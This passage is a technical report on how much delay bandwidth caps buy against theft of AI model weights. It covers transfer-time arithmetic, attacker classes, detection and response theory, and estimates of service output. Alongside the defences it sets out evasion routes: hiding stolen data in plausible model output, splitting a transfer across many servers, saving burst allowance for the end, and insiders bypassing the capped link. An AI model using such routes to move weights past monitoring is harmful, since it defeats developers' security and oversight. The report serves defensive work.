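# How Much Lead Time Bandwidth Caps Buy Against Theft of AI Model Weights

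## What a bandwidth cap is and the delay it promises

A bandwidth cap is an enforced limit on how much data can leave a computer system in a given time. AI developers can use such caps to protect their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the owner's involvement. The weight files are very large, so a cap can stretch a theft from minutes to days or weeks, during which the owner may notice and stop it.

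Security specialists call data that leaves a protected computing environment egress, and the unauthorised removal of data exfiltration. In May 2025 the AI developer Anthropic announced preliminary egress limits for its own systems, which it describes as a way to turn the size of the weights into a security advantage. The size of that advantage depends on how large the model is, how tight the cap is and what the defender does with the added time.

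### Model weights and where they sit

A large language model, an AI system that produces text, is a long series of calculations using billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the output is good. After that they stay fixed, and the model combines them with the user's input again for every token (a word or part of a word) of the answer.

The weights therefore hold most of what the developer paid for. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American policy research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs. According to RAND, the thief still needs computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights themselves.

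The weights of a leading AI model are far larger than most secrets worth stealing. They take up terabytes (a terabyte, TB, is a thousand gigabytes, GB), while a modern encryption key takes up a few dozen bytes and a design document perhaps a few megabytes. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, compares 2 TB of weights with 1 kilobyte of a developer's most important research secrets. Dean calls this a difference of around a million times, but the two figures give a ratio of two billion. Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 proposal for egress limits, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research), relies on the unusual size of the weights, and RAND likewise expects size to make theft easier to monitor or prevent.

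When nobody is using a model, its weights are stored as ordinary files. To answer questions, servers load them into the memory of specialised processors. The French AI company Mistral states in its instructions for Mistral Large 3 that one server with eight Nvidia H200 processors can run the 675-billion-parameter model in a format that uses one byte per parameter (a learned number). A busy service runs many servers, so many complete copies of the weights may exist at once. These copies cannot all be kept offline, because customers expect the service to be available at any hour. RAND counts this need for availability among the main constraints on isolating a commercial model.

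Customers, however, do not need the weights. They send a question and get back text, usually a few kilobytes per answer. Because answers are so much smaller than the weights, the developer can cap outbound bandwidth to leave room for them and as little as possible for anything else.

### How a developer can enforce a cap

The simplest cap is a software limit. A network device at the edge of the protected environment measures outgoing traffic and delays or discards whatever exceeds a set rate. A traffic budget works over a longer period, such as a day. The device counts the bytes that leave and blocks further outgoing traffic when the total reaches the allowance. A developer can also connect the protected machines to the outside through a physical link too slow to exceed the cap.

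How a cap is enforced matters once an attacker has broken in. An attacker who controls the device that enforces a software limit can raise the limit, and one who controls the counter that tracks a data budget can reset it, but a remote intruder cannot increase the physical capacity of a cable. Software limits and budgets are therefore only as secure as the equipment they run on, which should be separate from the machines that hold the weights.

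*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, 2026) illustrates the principle with a single wire that carries at most 100 GB a day out of a processor. An attacker who fully controls the processor still cannot remove more than that in a day. Rinberg favors such a mechanism partly because its code should run to fewer than 200 lines, which engineers can check easily.

Legitimate traffic is uneven, and a flat limit per second would slow customers down at busy moments. Network engineers handle this with a token bucket, in which a "token" is a permission to send data, unrelated to a language model's tokens. The device adds tokens to a notional bucket at a fixed rate, and every outgoing byte uses some up. In quiet periods they accumulate, up to a maximum called the burst size. When traffic picks up, it can run at the full speed of the line until the bucket is empty. Juniper Networks'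 *Dual Token Bucket Algorithms* describes the result as a limit on average throughput that still allows bursts up to a maximum number of bytes. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* notes that a sender gets no extra bandwidth when other senders are idle, so the allocation works as a true cap.

The most data that can leave in time t is b + r × t, where r is the rate at which the bucket refills and b is the burst size. Juniper Networks' *Determining Proper Burst Size for Traffic Policers* warns that a very large burst size can let traffic exceed the bandwidth limit for an extended period. If b were as large as the model, a thief who found the bucket full could take all the weights in one burst. A developer can guard against this by adding a hard daily total, which still allows short bursts but blocks outbound traffic once the day's allowance is used up.

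Blocking all outbound traffic would also cut off customers, so the developer has to set the cap some way above normal traffic. The gap between the two is the headroom.

### Transfer time and the four-week cap

The delay follows from one division. If T is the transfer time, meaning the time it takes to move a full set of weights out through the cap, then

T = size / rate

Developers of closed models seldom publish their models' sizes, but Mistral (2026) lists a total of 1.05 trillion parameters for Mistral Large 4. The model sends each token through a small part of the network, so only 52 billion parameters are active at a time, but a thief would need all of them. The model serves here only as an example of size, because Mistral has made its weights public. Stanciuc (2026) reported the release on 29 October 2026 in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

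At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 1.05 TB, or 8.4 trillion bits. A link of 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) can transfer them in 14 minutes. To make the transfer take four weeks, or about 2.42 million seconds, the developer would have to limit the rate to about 3.5 megabits per second (Mbit/s), which is 37.5 GB a day. This limit is the four-week cap, and it is 2,880 times slower than the 10 Gbit/s link.

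| Limit on outgoing data | Data per day | Transfer time for 1.05 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 108 TB | 14 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 10.8 TB | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 1.08 TB | 23 hours 20 minutes |
| 9.3 Mbit/s | 100 GB | 10.5 days |
| 3.5 Mbit/s (the four-week cap) | 37.5 GB | 28 days |
| 0.13 Mbit/s | 1.44 GB | 2 years |

A token bucket changes these figures only slightly if the burst size is modest. If the four-week cap allows bursts of up to one day's allowance, a thief who starts with a full bucket can send the first 37.5 GB over a 10 Gbit/s line in 30 seconds. The rest must go out at the refill rate, so the whole transfer takes 27 days instead of 28.

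The delay depends as much on the size of the model as on the rate. Under the four-week cap, the same 1.05 trillion parameters would take eight weeks to leave if the developer stores them at two bytes each, and two weeks at half a byte each. A commenter on Rinberg's post estimates that the weights of current leading models take up between 1 and 10 TB, partly because Elon Musk has said that his company xAI's Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters. At 10 TB, the four-week cap would delay a thief by 267 days. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, did the same calculation for GPT-4 and found that 2 TB of weights would take 2,000 days to leave at 1 GB of unfiltered traffic a day, but added that compression could reduce this.

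T is the shortest time a thief needs to move the given number of bytes through the capped exit, assuming the thief uses the entire allowance. A thief who uses only a tenth of the allowance, to keep the service running and avoid suspicion, needs ten times as long, or 280 days under the four-week cap.

The rate in the formula also must be the total across all exits. Rinberg gives the example of an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and takes one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If every server had its own limit of 3.5 Mbit/s and no limit applied to the group, each could send its share of about 105 megabytes in four minutes, so the per-server limits would offer almost no protection.

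A developer may not be able to run its service under a cap this tight. Rinberg estimates that OpenAI produces roughly 1 TB of text a day, and the four-week cap would let through less than 4 percent of that. The cap is used here to compare delays, and no large AI service is known to use it.

### From minutes to weeks, and from weeks to years

A longer transfer helps the defender only if the extra time allows something to happen that otherwise could not. Rinberg distinguishes three settings on this basis. In the first, the theft ends before people can intervene. The 14-minute transfer is an example, because even if an alarm goes off at once, the weights are likely to be gone by the time anyone has understood it and decided what to do. In the second, the theft lasts days or weeks, which gives people time to investigate and act. In the third, it takes so long, for example two years, that newer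 models have meaningfully overtaken the stolen one by the time the thief has all of it.

In Rinberg's account, the cap moves the defender from the first setting to the second, where monitoring and response must stop the theft. The more data the thief takes per day, the greater the chance that the defender notices. If monitoring is good enough to catch any large diversion of traffic, the thief has to keep to a small fraction of the cap, and the theft takes years instead of weeks. For example, if stealing a 1.05 TB model would take four weeks at the full cap, a thief who uses only about one twenty-sixth of the cap needs two years.

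A cap could in principle reach the third setting without any monitoring, but for the same model it would have to be about 1.44 GB a day. A large service sends far more than that to its customers, so a cap alone would usually reach only the second setting.

The time that matters to the defender is therefore the lead time, the part of the transfer time in which they can still notice and stop the theft. If they discover a four-week transfer on day 27, they have one day of lead time left. If they don't discover it until day 40, the cap has delayed the theft by four weeks but not prevented it.

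### Who counts as a capable attacker

Whether a defender notices in time depends heavily on who the thief is. RAND sorts attacking operations into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, by their people, time, money and existing access. OC1 covers hobbyists, and OC2 covers individual professional hackers with up to $10,000 and several weeks to spend. For bandwidth caps, a capable attacker is one in OC3, OC4 or OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, reproduces the full definitions.

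| Class | Team | Duration | Budget for the operation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 | 10 experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal hacker groups, industrial espionage organisations, insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
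| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

Insiders fit the OC3 row only loosely. A disgruntled employee has far less money and expertise than a criminal syndicate but already has access to sensitive systems. RAND groups the two together because defending robustly against either takes a similar investment, even though the defences needed only partly overlap.

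The budgets also understate what states can do, because they cover a single operation and a state can draw on tools and infrastructure it has already paid for. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. The classes are points on a continuum, so a real attacker may fall between two of them.

The length of the attacker's operation matters most for a cap. Even the OC3 operation runs for several months, longer than a transfer would take under the four-week cap, and the OC4 and OC5 operations run for a year or more. These attackers can wait for the transfer to finish, unless the defender finds it first.

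A cap has four weaknesses against such attackers. First, skilled intruders can stay undetected in a network for far longer than four weeks, and RAND states that most advanced persistent threats, the long-running intrusions typical of state groups, last for years before anyone finds them. Second, an insider can bypass the capped link by carrying the weights out on a storage device. Third, keys and login credentials are so small that a cap does not slow their theft, and an attacker may be able to use them to pose as an authorised user or unlock copies of the weights kept elsewhere. Fourth, a rival who obtains the training recipe (the methods, code and settings used to produce the model) may be able to build a similar model without taking the weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that such knowledge can leak through a conversation or a visible screen.

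## Theory: when delay stops a theft and when it does not

Bandwidth caps protect data using a principle engineers have long applied to buildings. Engineers assume a determined burglar can eventually get through any safe, wall or fence, so they measure each barrier by how long it holds. That delay helps only if somebody notices the burglar and guards can arrive before the barrier gives way.

### How engineers rate safes and fences

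The standards organisation UL (2009) sorts burglary-resistant safes into classes such as TL-15 and TL-30. The number is how many minutes of working time the safe must withstand in an attack with tools, as the retailer Safe & Vault Store explains.

How long a barrier holds also depends on how the burglar works. *GSA Approved Security Vault Doors* (DoD Lock Program), published by the US military's lock office, lists three ratings for government vault doors. A door resists forced entry for 10 minutes of one person's work and covert entry for 30 minutes. It resists surreptitious entry, which is meant to leave no trace, for 20 hours, 120 times as long as forced entry. Someone stealing model weights faces a similar choice, because a fast transfer is easier to notice than a slow one.

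Under *§ 2001.43 Storage* in the US Code of Federal Regulations, an agency that keeps Top Secret papers in an approved container must add another safeguard. For example, a cleared employee can inspect the container every two hours, or an alarm can bring guards within 15 minutes. When the barrier is weaker, as in an open storage area with no other layers of protection around it, the guards must arrive within five minutes.

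The US military handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A* compares the guards' response time with the total time an intruder needs to break through the barriers and move between them. The count starts at the first point where a sensor can detect the intruder, so a fence before that point adds nothing to the total, however long it takes to climb.

### Timely detection and the EASI model

Much of the theory comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory that also studies how to protect nuclear sites. Mary Lynn Garcia, who worked there, wrote a standard textbook on the subject, *The Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (Garcia, 2001). She summed up the principle in an interview as "delay without detection is not effective" (Purvis, 2013). If the police need 20 minutes to reach a shop, she said, the shop needs more than 20 minutes of delay.

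Detection without delay also fails, because guards who learn of an intruder too late cannot stop the attack (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007). Their *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* recommends judging a site by timely detection, which is the probability of detecting the intruder while the guards still have time to intervene. The critical detection point is the last moment when the intruder still needs more time to finish than the guards need to respond.

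Whitehead and colleagues also do not count an alarm as a detection until a person has assessed it as genuine. For stolen weights, the detection time D should likewise run until someone has understood the alert, not just until a log records it.

Sandia's EASI model (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption) quantifies this principle. Bennett (1977) presented it in *EASI* as a method simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator, and Bennett and Sasser (1978) set out the full mathematics in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*. The user divides an attack into tasks, such as climbing a fence or forcing a door, and enters the expected time for each. The model then calculates two probabilities for each sensor along the way.

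The first is the probability that the guards receive an alarm, P(A):

P(A) = P(D) × P(C)

Here P(D) is the probability that the sensor detects the intruder, and P(C) is the probability that the message reaches the guards. The second is the probability that the guards arrive in time after such an alarm. It depends on the time the intruder still needs minus the guards' response time. If this difference has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model uses the approximation

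P(in time) = exp(1.7μ/σ) / (1 + exp(1.7μ/σ))

When the two times are equal on average, the guards have an even chance of arriving in time. If there are several sensors, the model calculates for each one the chance that it is the first to raise the alarm and that the guards then arrive in time, and adds these chances together.

In Bennett and Sasser's example, a saboteur needs 10.6 minutes to get past a fence, cross open ground, force two locked doors and reach a vital component. The guards need four minutes to respond, and a message reaches them 90 percent of the time.

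| Sensor | Chance of detection | Time the saboteur still needs | Chance that guards arrive in time after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera outside the building | 30% | 7.6 minutes | Nearly 100% |
| Sensor on the outer door | 97% | 3.6 minutes | 13% |
| Sensor on the inner door | 97% | 0.1 minutes | Practically 0% |

By these figures, the guards receive at least one alarm in about 99 percent of attacks but stop the saboteur in only 35 percent, because the two good sensors come after the critical detection point and the camera, which comes before it, usually misses the saboteur. If the camera's chance of detection rises to 80 percent, the guards succeed 75 percent of the time. If they keep the same camera but respond in two minutes instead of four, they succeed 91 percent of the time.

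The model assumes that the sensors fail independently. This is more plausible for a camera and a door switch than for computers, where a single intruder may be able to disable the monitoring and the barrier together. Gordon and Wyss (2005), also at Sandia, compared two methods for analysing sites where computers control the physical security, because analysts of such sites need to model how the computer and physical systems affect each other.

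### Schwartau's rule for computer networks

The American security consultant Winn Schwartau brought the same reasoning to computer networks. His formal statement of it is *Time-based security explained* (Schwartau, 1998). By his account in Times Higher Education, he and a colleague worked out the idea on bar napkins in Warsaw while they waited for their hosts. In a later article, Schwartau writes the rule as

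P > D + R

P is how long the protection holds, D is how long it takes to detect the attack, and R is how long it takes to react. Schwartau doubts that anyone can measure P for a network, because software has unknown flaws and administrators make mistakes. He therefore sets P to zero and calculates the exposure time, E = D + R, during which an intruder can act freely.

In Schwartau's example, an intrusion detection system notices an attack in 10 seconds. Notifying someone takes two minutes, getting that person to a suitable computer takes five, and fixing the problem takes two more. The exposure is 9 minutes 10 seconds. Schwartau admits that five minutes is generous to the defender, and that notification can take as long as 64 hours, from 5 p.m. on a Friday to 9 a.m. on a Monday.

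A bandwidth cap provides what Schwartau found missing, a protection time that the defender can calculate. In his slides *Analogue Network Security* (Schwartau, 2015), he himself calculates it by dividing the size of a file by the bandwidth, and he treats the file as vulnerable if the exposure time is longer than the result. A 100 MB file leaves in about one second over a 1 Gbit/s line, so any longer exposure is enough to lose it. On another slide, he proposes slowing a connection a thousandfold, from 1 GB to 1 MB per second.

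In 9 minutes 10 seconds, a thief with a 10 Gbit/s line could take about 690 GB, or roughly two-thirds of the 1.05 TB example model. Under the four-week cap, the thief could take only about 240 MB in that time, or 0.02 percent of the weights.

### How long the transfer has to last

For a capped transfer, T takes the place of P, and the theft fails if

D + R < T

The defender can calculate T and rehearse R but cannot know D in advance. The simplest assumption is that detection comes at a constant rate λ per day, so a theft still undetected by the twentieth day is as likely to be detected that day as it was on the first. The mean detection time is then 1/λ, and the chance that a theft is still undetected after t days is exp(−λt).

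To stop the theft, the defender has to notice it within the first T − R days. This period is the lead time, and its end corresponds to Sandia's critical detection point. The chance of stopping the theft is

1 − exp(−λ(T − R)) if T > R, and zero otherwise.

For a 90 percent chance, exp(−λ(T − R)) must fall to 0.1, which happens when λ(T − R) is about 2.3. The transfer must therefore last at least

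T = R + 2.3/λ

The table applies this to the 1.05 TB model. The last column shows the defender's chances under the four-week cap.

| Mean detection time | Response time | T for a 90% chance | Cap that gives this T | Chance of stopping a 28-day transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4 hours | 2.5 days | 425 GB a day | Over 99.9% |
| 10 days | 1 day | 24 days | 44 GB a day | 93% |
| 30 days | 2 days | 71 days | 15 GB a day | 58% |
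| 1 year | 1 day | About 840 days | 1.25 GB a day | 7% |

The four-week cap works well for a defender who usually notices a theft within ten days, but it hardly helps one who takes a year on average. That average is plausible against state groups, whose intrusions mostly last for years, as RAND noted.

Using averages in Schwartau's rule can mislead a defender. If detection takes 10 days on average and response takes one day, D + R averages 11 days, but the defender has only a 63 percent chance of stopping a transfer that takes 11 days. A 90 percent chance requires a transfer time of 24 days and a 99 percent chance requires 47 days, so each tenfold reduction in the risk of failure requires another 23 days.

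When detection takes days, faster detection usually helps more than a faster response. Against a 28-day transfer, cutting the response time from a day to nothing would raise the same defender's chances of stopping the theft from 93 to 94 percent. Halving the mean detection time to five days instead would raise them to 99.5 percent. Response time mattered more in Bennett and Sasser's example because the guards needed four minutes to respond to an attack that lasted less than eleven.

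The same is true of the uncapped 14-minute transfer. If people need nine minutes to respond, as in Schwartau's example, the mean detection time must be about two minutes for a 90 percent chance of stopping it, at any hour of any day. If they need 15 minutes, they have no chance. In practice only an automatic cut-off can stop such a transfer, and even one that acts instantly needs a mean detection time of six minutes or less for the same 90 percent chance.

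An automatic cut-off also interrupts paying customers whenever a false alarm triggers it. As a partial remedy, Whitehead and colleagues describe requiring two unrelated sensors to react at about the same time. If each gives one false alarm an hour and both must react within the same minute, false alarms fall to about one every 60 hours. But a thief then needs to avoid only one of the two sensors.

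### When detection does not come at a constant rate

The formula also assumes that any theft will be noticed if it goes on long enough, which is not true of methods the monitoring cannot detect. If one thief in five uses such a method and is willing to wait, the chance of stopping a theft cannot exceed 80 percent, however tight the cap.

Differences between thieves matter even when the defender can detect every thief. Suppose that half of all thefts have a mean detection time of one day and the other half 19 days. The overall mean is still 10 days, but a 24-day transfer now gives the defender only an 85 percent chance of stopping the theft. Reaching 90 percent takes almost 32 days, and the more careful thieves commit nearly all the thefts that succeed.

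Regular checks help the defender by limiting how long a theft can go undetected. Suppose a developer reconciles all outgoing traffic with customer requests once a week, and this check always reveals a theft in progress. Detection then takes at most seven days, and if the response takes one more day, any transfer longer than eight days is certain to fail. If detection were instead equally likely at any moment, with the same average time of 3.5 days, the defender would have only a 90 percent chance of stopping a nine-day transfer. The two-hour inspections of Top Secret containers follow the same logic. The check must be reliable, however, because a thief who passes it once can probably pass it again.

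Nuclear sites use similar checks against insiders. Durán and Wyss's *Probabilistic Basis and Assessment Methodology For Effectiveness of Protecting Nuclear Materials* extends the Sandia approach to include material control and accountability, the procedures a site uses to track its nuclear material. Model weights are harder to protect this way because a thief copies them and leaves the original in place. An inventory would show nothing missing, so the developer has to count the data that leaves instead.

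The speed of the transfer may also affect the chance of detection. If the daily risk is proportional to the speed, a thief gains nothing by slowing down, because halving the speed halves the daily risk but doubles the length of the transfer. Slowing down reduces the total risk only if the daily risk falls faster than the speed, for example because the monitoring reacts only to traffic above a certain level.

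A cap can act as an alarm as well as a delay. Suppose a service under the four-week cap normally sends 30 GB a day, which leaves 7.5 GB of headroom. A thief who tries to exceed the headroom pushes total traffic up to the cap, so customers' answers slow down or fail and someone is likely to investigate. A thief who stays within the headroom needs 140 days instead of 28. Without a cap, the same extra traffic might go unnoticed on a fast line with spare capacity.

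A patient thief can speed up at the end. Whitehead and colleagues assume that an intruder avoids detection until the critical detection point and then hurries, because an alarm after that comes too late to stop the theft. Under the four-week cap, a defender who needs a day to respond cannot stop a thief from taking the last 37.5 GB, or 3.6 percent of the weights, at the full rate the cap allows. If the response takes a week, the thief needs to stay hidden only for the first three-quarters of the data. A large burst allowance makes this worse, since the thief can save it for the end.

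### Thieves who resume and thieves who go round

Cutting off a transfer does not remove the thief from the network. In Sandia's terms, the guards must first interrupt the intruder and then neutralise them. EASI calculates only the chance of interruption. Whitehead and colleagues treat neutralisation as a separate probability and note that there is no accepted standard method for calculating it.

A thief who keeps access, or regains it, can continue where the transfer stopped. Suppose the defender blocks a four-week transfer after 20 days but overlooks a second way in. The thief has 71 percent of the weights and needs only eight more days. With a mean detection time of 10 days and a response time of one day, the chance of stopping the second attempt is 50 percent, compared with 93 percent for the first. If less than a day's data had been left to send, the second attempt would have finished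 before the defender could respond. The defender therefore has to find every way in before reopening the connection, and this may take much longer than blocking it.

T starts when the first part of the weights leaves, so the time an intruder spends in the network beforehand does not use up any of the lead time. An intruder who has been inside for a year still needs four weeks to get the model out through the cap. The earlier stay also gives the defender more chances to prevent the theft entirely by finding the intruder before the transfer starts.

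However, the intruder can use their time inside to prepare a way around the cap. They might find an exit it does not cover, take control of the device that enforces it or learn what the monitoring misses. Whitehead and colleagues judge a site by its critical path, the route on which guards are least likely to interrupt an intruder. A cap adds time only to the routes it covers. If another exit can carry the weights out in an hour, T for the whole system is an hour.

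Insiders may not need preparation. Whitehead and colleagues note that an insider can start at any point along the path, so the barriers and sensors before that point have no effect. An employee who already works beside the storage systems can skip the break-in and perhaps the capped connection.

### Caps that work without detection

All of these conditions apply to a cap that buys time. As Rinberg's two-year example showed, a cap needs no detection if T is longer than the weights' shelf life, which is how long stolen weights remain worth having. The principle that delay before detection is worthless then does not hold. It suits nuclear sites because a thief can still use stolen uranium years later.

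If the weights of the 1.05 TB model were worth stealing for one year, a cap of less than 2.9 GB a day would be enough. If they were worth stealing for only six months, the cap could be about 5.8 GB a day. The four-week cap would be enough only for weights that lose their value in under 28 days. The shelf life runs from the model's release, while T runs from the start of the theft, so a thief who starts late has less time. A developer cannot count on a late start, because an intruder may already be in the network on the day of release.

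A cap that does not meet this condition may still reduce what the thief gains. If the weights keep their value for two years and a cautious thief needs 280 days to take them, the thief has about 450 days left to use them.

A cap meant to delay theft beyond the weights' shelf life has to stay in force for that whole period. Over a year or more, an attacker has many opportunities to raise the limit or find another way to get the weights out. The developer therefore has to check the equipment that enforces the cap, even if nobody examines the traffic passing through it.

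## Calculations of how long theft takes through a working AI service

A developer cannot set a cap below the amount of output it sells, so the delay depends on the size of the weights relative to that output. Published calculations range from about one day to more than 16 years, mainly because of different assumptions about how much of the traffic a thief could use.

### Greenblatt's comparison of output and weights

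In February 2024 Greenblatt proposed capping the total amount of data that can leave a data centre while a model is in service. If the cap is smaller than the weights, a thief cannot get the whole model out over the network, even after taking control of every server. This works only if a top model's output over its working life takes up less space than its weights, or can be compressed until it does.

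Greenblatt gave an economic reason to think the two might be similar in size. A developer that runs its best model on vastly more tokens than it used for training should usually have spent more on training. The model should therefore process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens in use as in training, and perhaps fewer. Under the Chinchilla rule, a guideline for using computing power efficiently in training, a model is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. If it processes as many tokens in use as in training, it also handles about 20 tokens per parameter in use.

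Most of these are input tokens, such as customers' questions and documents, which do not have to leave the data centre. If one token in ten is output, the service sends out two tokens per parameter. At two bytes per token and one byte per parameter, the output is four times the size of the weights.

Greenblatt hoped that compression would close such gaps. He did the calculation for GPT-6, then a future model, assuming it had 100 TB of weights. If it wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the world's 8 billion people, and the developer could compress the text to 0.1 bits per token, which he called optimistic, the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. At two bytes per token, they would take up 1,600 TB, 16 times the size of the weights, so the result depends almost entirely on the compression.

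Greenblatt gave about a 25 percent chance that such a scheme could cheaply prevent anyone from stealing the weights without breaching the data centre's physical security. He gave about a 60 percent chance to the weaker claim that compressing output and restricting uploads would be a useful layer of defence. These odds are one informed person's judgement. He wrote that he was not a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the post.

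The argument applies only to a developer's best model. Developers often train smaller models for longer than the Chinchilla rule suggests to make them cheap to run. These models can produce far more tokens than they have parameters. Greenblatt later found his proposal somewhat less compelling because OpenAI in particular was moving towards smaller models. He guessed, with very low confidence, that its o1-mini had about 100 billion parameters. The change in his view was limited because such models produce many of their tokens in long chains of reasoning, which the developer does not need to send to the customer.

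### Model sizes and traffic in 2026

The largest models have not kept shrinking. Mistral Large 4 has more than ten times as many parameters as Greenblatt guessed o1-mini had. One commenter on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimated that the weights of leading models take up 1 to 10 TB. The commenter also cited Musk's statement that Grok 5 will have 6 trillion parameters, and a February 2026 report in which Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte". The top of the commenter's range, 10 TB, is still a tenth of what Greenblatt assumed for GPT-6.

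Traffic has grown much faster. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reported that its models processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in 2024, about 480 trillion a year later and more than 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. The APIs that Google sells to other companies handled about 19 billion tokens a minute, and Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) later put that figure at about 22 billion. OpenAI (2025) reported 6 billion tokens a minute on its developer API in October 2025, not counting ChatGPT.

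These totals include the text that models read. The same commenter assumes that 10 percent of tokens are output, but the share may be lower. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) tracks traffic on a service that passes requests to many developers' models. It lists output shares of about 2 and 3 percent for two OpenAI models in late November 2026.

Google's total allows a rough test of Greenblatt's argument. The table assumes that the top model stays in service for six months and handles a tenth of all tokens, the share Greenblatt assumed for GPT-4.

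| Output as a share of all tokens | Output in six months | Size at 2 bytes per token | Size at 0.1 bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 58 trillion tokens | 115 TB | 0.7 TB |
| 10% | 192 trillion tokens | 384 TB | 2.4 TB |

Without compression, the output would be at least 11 times as large as the weights, even for a 10 TB model. With Greenblatt's optimistic compression, the output would be smaller than a 10 TB model but possibly more than twice as large as a 1 TB model. Google is an extreme case because it builds AI into products with billions of users. The same calculation for OpenAI's developer interface in October 2025 gives 9 to 32 TB without compression, still more than most estimates of a model's size. At this level of use, a cap can delay a theft, but the near-guarantee would need both a very large model and very strong compression.

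### One day at full capacity

Rinberg's post reaches a similar conclusion from daily traffic. If OpenAI sends out about 1 TB of text a day and a leading model is also about 1 TB, a cap just large enough for customer traffic would delay a thief by about a day.

The estimate of 1 TB a day is rough. It starts from OpenRouter, the service that Vantage tracks, which handled about 1 trillion tokens a day in November 2025. Rinberg converts this to 500 GB at two bytes per token, assumes that half is output and guesses that OpenAI produces four times as much output as OpenRouter. However, 1 trillion tokens at two bytes each take up 2 TB, so the same steps should give 4 TB a day. Rinberg acknowledges that half is probably too high a share for output. With 10 percent instead, the corrected result is 0.8 TB a day, close to the original estimate.

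OpenAI's figure of six billion tokens a minute through its developer interface supports this order of magnitude. That is 8.6 trillion tokens a day, and if 3 to 10 percent of them are output, the interface sends out 0.5 to 1.7 TB a day, not counting ChatGPT's output.

The commenter estimated a higher figure, 1 to 10 TB a day for each data centre. The commenter divided Google's July 2025 output among ten data centres, which gives 700 GB a day each, and then assumed that traffic grew 16-fold over the next eight months. According to Google's later announcement, traffic had grown only about threefold by May 2026, which brings the figure to roughly 2 TB a day. Since the commenter puts the size of the weights at 1 to 10 TB, theft at full capacity would take between half a day and five days.

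Small add-ons to a model get even less protection. A company can adapt a public model by training a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that may take up only 100 MB. In Rinberg's example, a team that sends out 1 GB a day could lose such a file in 2.4 hours.

### Headroom and covert share

Another commenter objected that a thief who used the whole cap would block every customer's request for 24 hours, which somebody would surely notice. The commenter argued that the real limit depends on the headroom and on how long an obvious attack can continue before someone stops it. Rinberg agreed and described the one-day figure as a minimum that holds even if nobody is watching.

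The transfer time for a thief who wants to stay hidden is therefore

T = size / (cap × covert share)

where the covert share is the fraction of the capped traffic that the thief can use without being noticed. The table shows T for the 1.05 TB model if a service normally sends out 1 TB a day and the developer sets the cap at 1.25 TB.

| Covert share | Stolen data per day | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|
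| 100% (customers receive nothing) | 1.25 TB | 20 hours |
| 20% (all the headroom) | 250 GB | 4.2 days |
| 5% | 62.5 GB | 17 days |
| 1% | 12.5 GB | 84 days |
| 0.1% | 1.25 GB | 2.3 years |

If the developer regularly checks outgoing traffic against customer requests, 250 GB a day of unexplained data should stand out, so the thief has to hide the stolen data inside the answers to those requests.

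Daily peaks make the headroom larger. If average traffic is half of what the service sends at its busiest hour, a flat limit set for that hour leaves half the capacity free over the day. A cap on the daily total avoids this, but the developer would have to keep raising it as traffic grows. Google's token count rose almost sevenfold in a year, or about 17 percent a month. A service growing that fast would use up headroom of 25 percent in six weeks. Each increase in the cap shortens T unless the models grow as well.

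Greenblatt expected data hidden in answers to move slowly. He doubted that a thief could run large amounts of fake traffic for long, and thought that altering answers to real customers instead would make those answers noticeably strange or worse. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) try to limit the share of traffic that can carry hidden data by checking whether the model could have produced a given answer. They calculate that limiting hidden data to 0.5 percent of traffic would extend the theft of a 1 TB model from about one day to more than 200 days.

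Karvonen had earlier suggested a tight limit only on text that a second language model rates as improbable. A service could then let through 100 MB of such text a day, most of it false alarms, and a thief restricted to that allowance would need 20,000 days to take 2 TB. But Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues later noted that a capable thief can hide data in text that looks probable, which would not count towards the limit.

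### Separate caps for separate sites

A developer with several data centres can give each its own cap. If ten sites share the 1 TB of daily output equally, each needs to send only about 100 GB a day. A thief who has broken into one site and uses its whole allowance needs 10.5 days to steal the 1.05 TB model, instead of about one day under a single cap for the whole service. At a covert share of 10 percent of the site's allowance, the theft takes 105 days.

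This works only if the sites are separate in practice. As in Rinberg's example of 10,000 servers, a thief who controls all ten sites can take a share of the weights from each and finish in about a day. So can a thief in one site who can send data through the others over the company's internal network. The developer therefore has to cap the connections between sites too. Each site also needs headroom for failures elsewhere, because if one of ten goes offline, the other nine must each carry 11 percent more traffic.

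Staff may need a separate cap, because those who test a model or analyse its logs can download large amounts of data. Greenblatt accepted that they might account for a high fraction of all output. He suggested moving some of this work to a neighbouring data centre with similar restrictions. Stolen weights could still reach that building, but the developer would control the computers in it.

### The formula of Brown and colleagues

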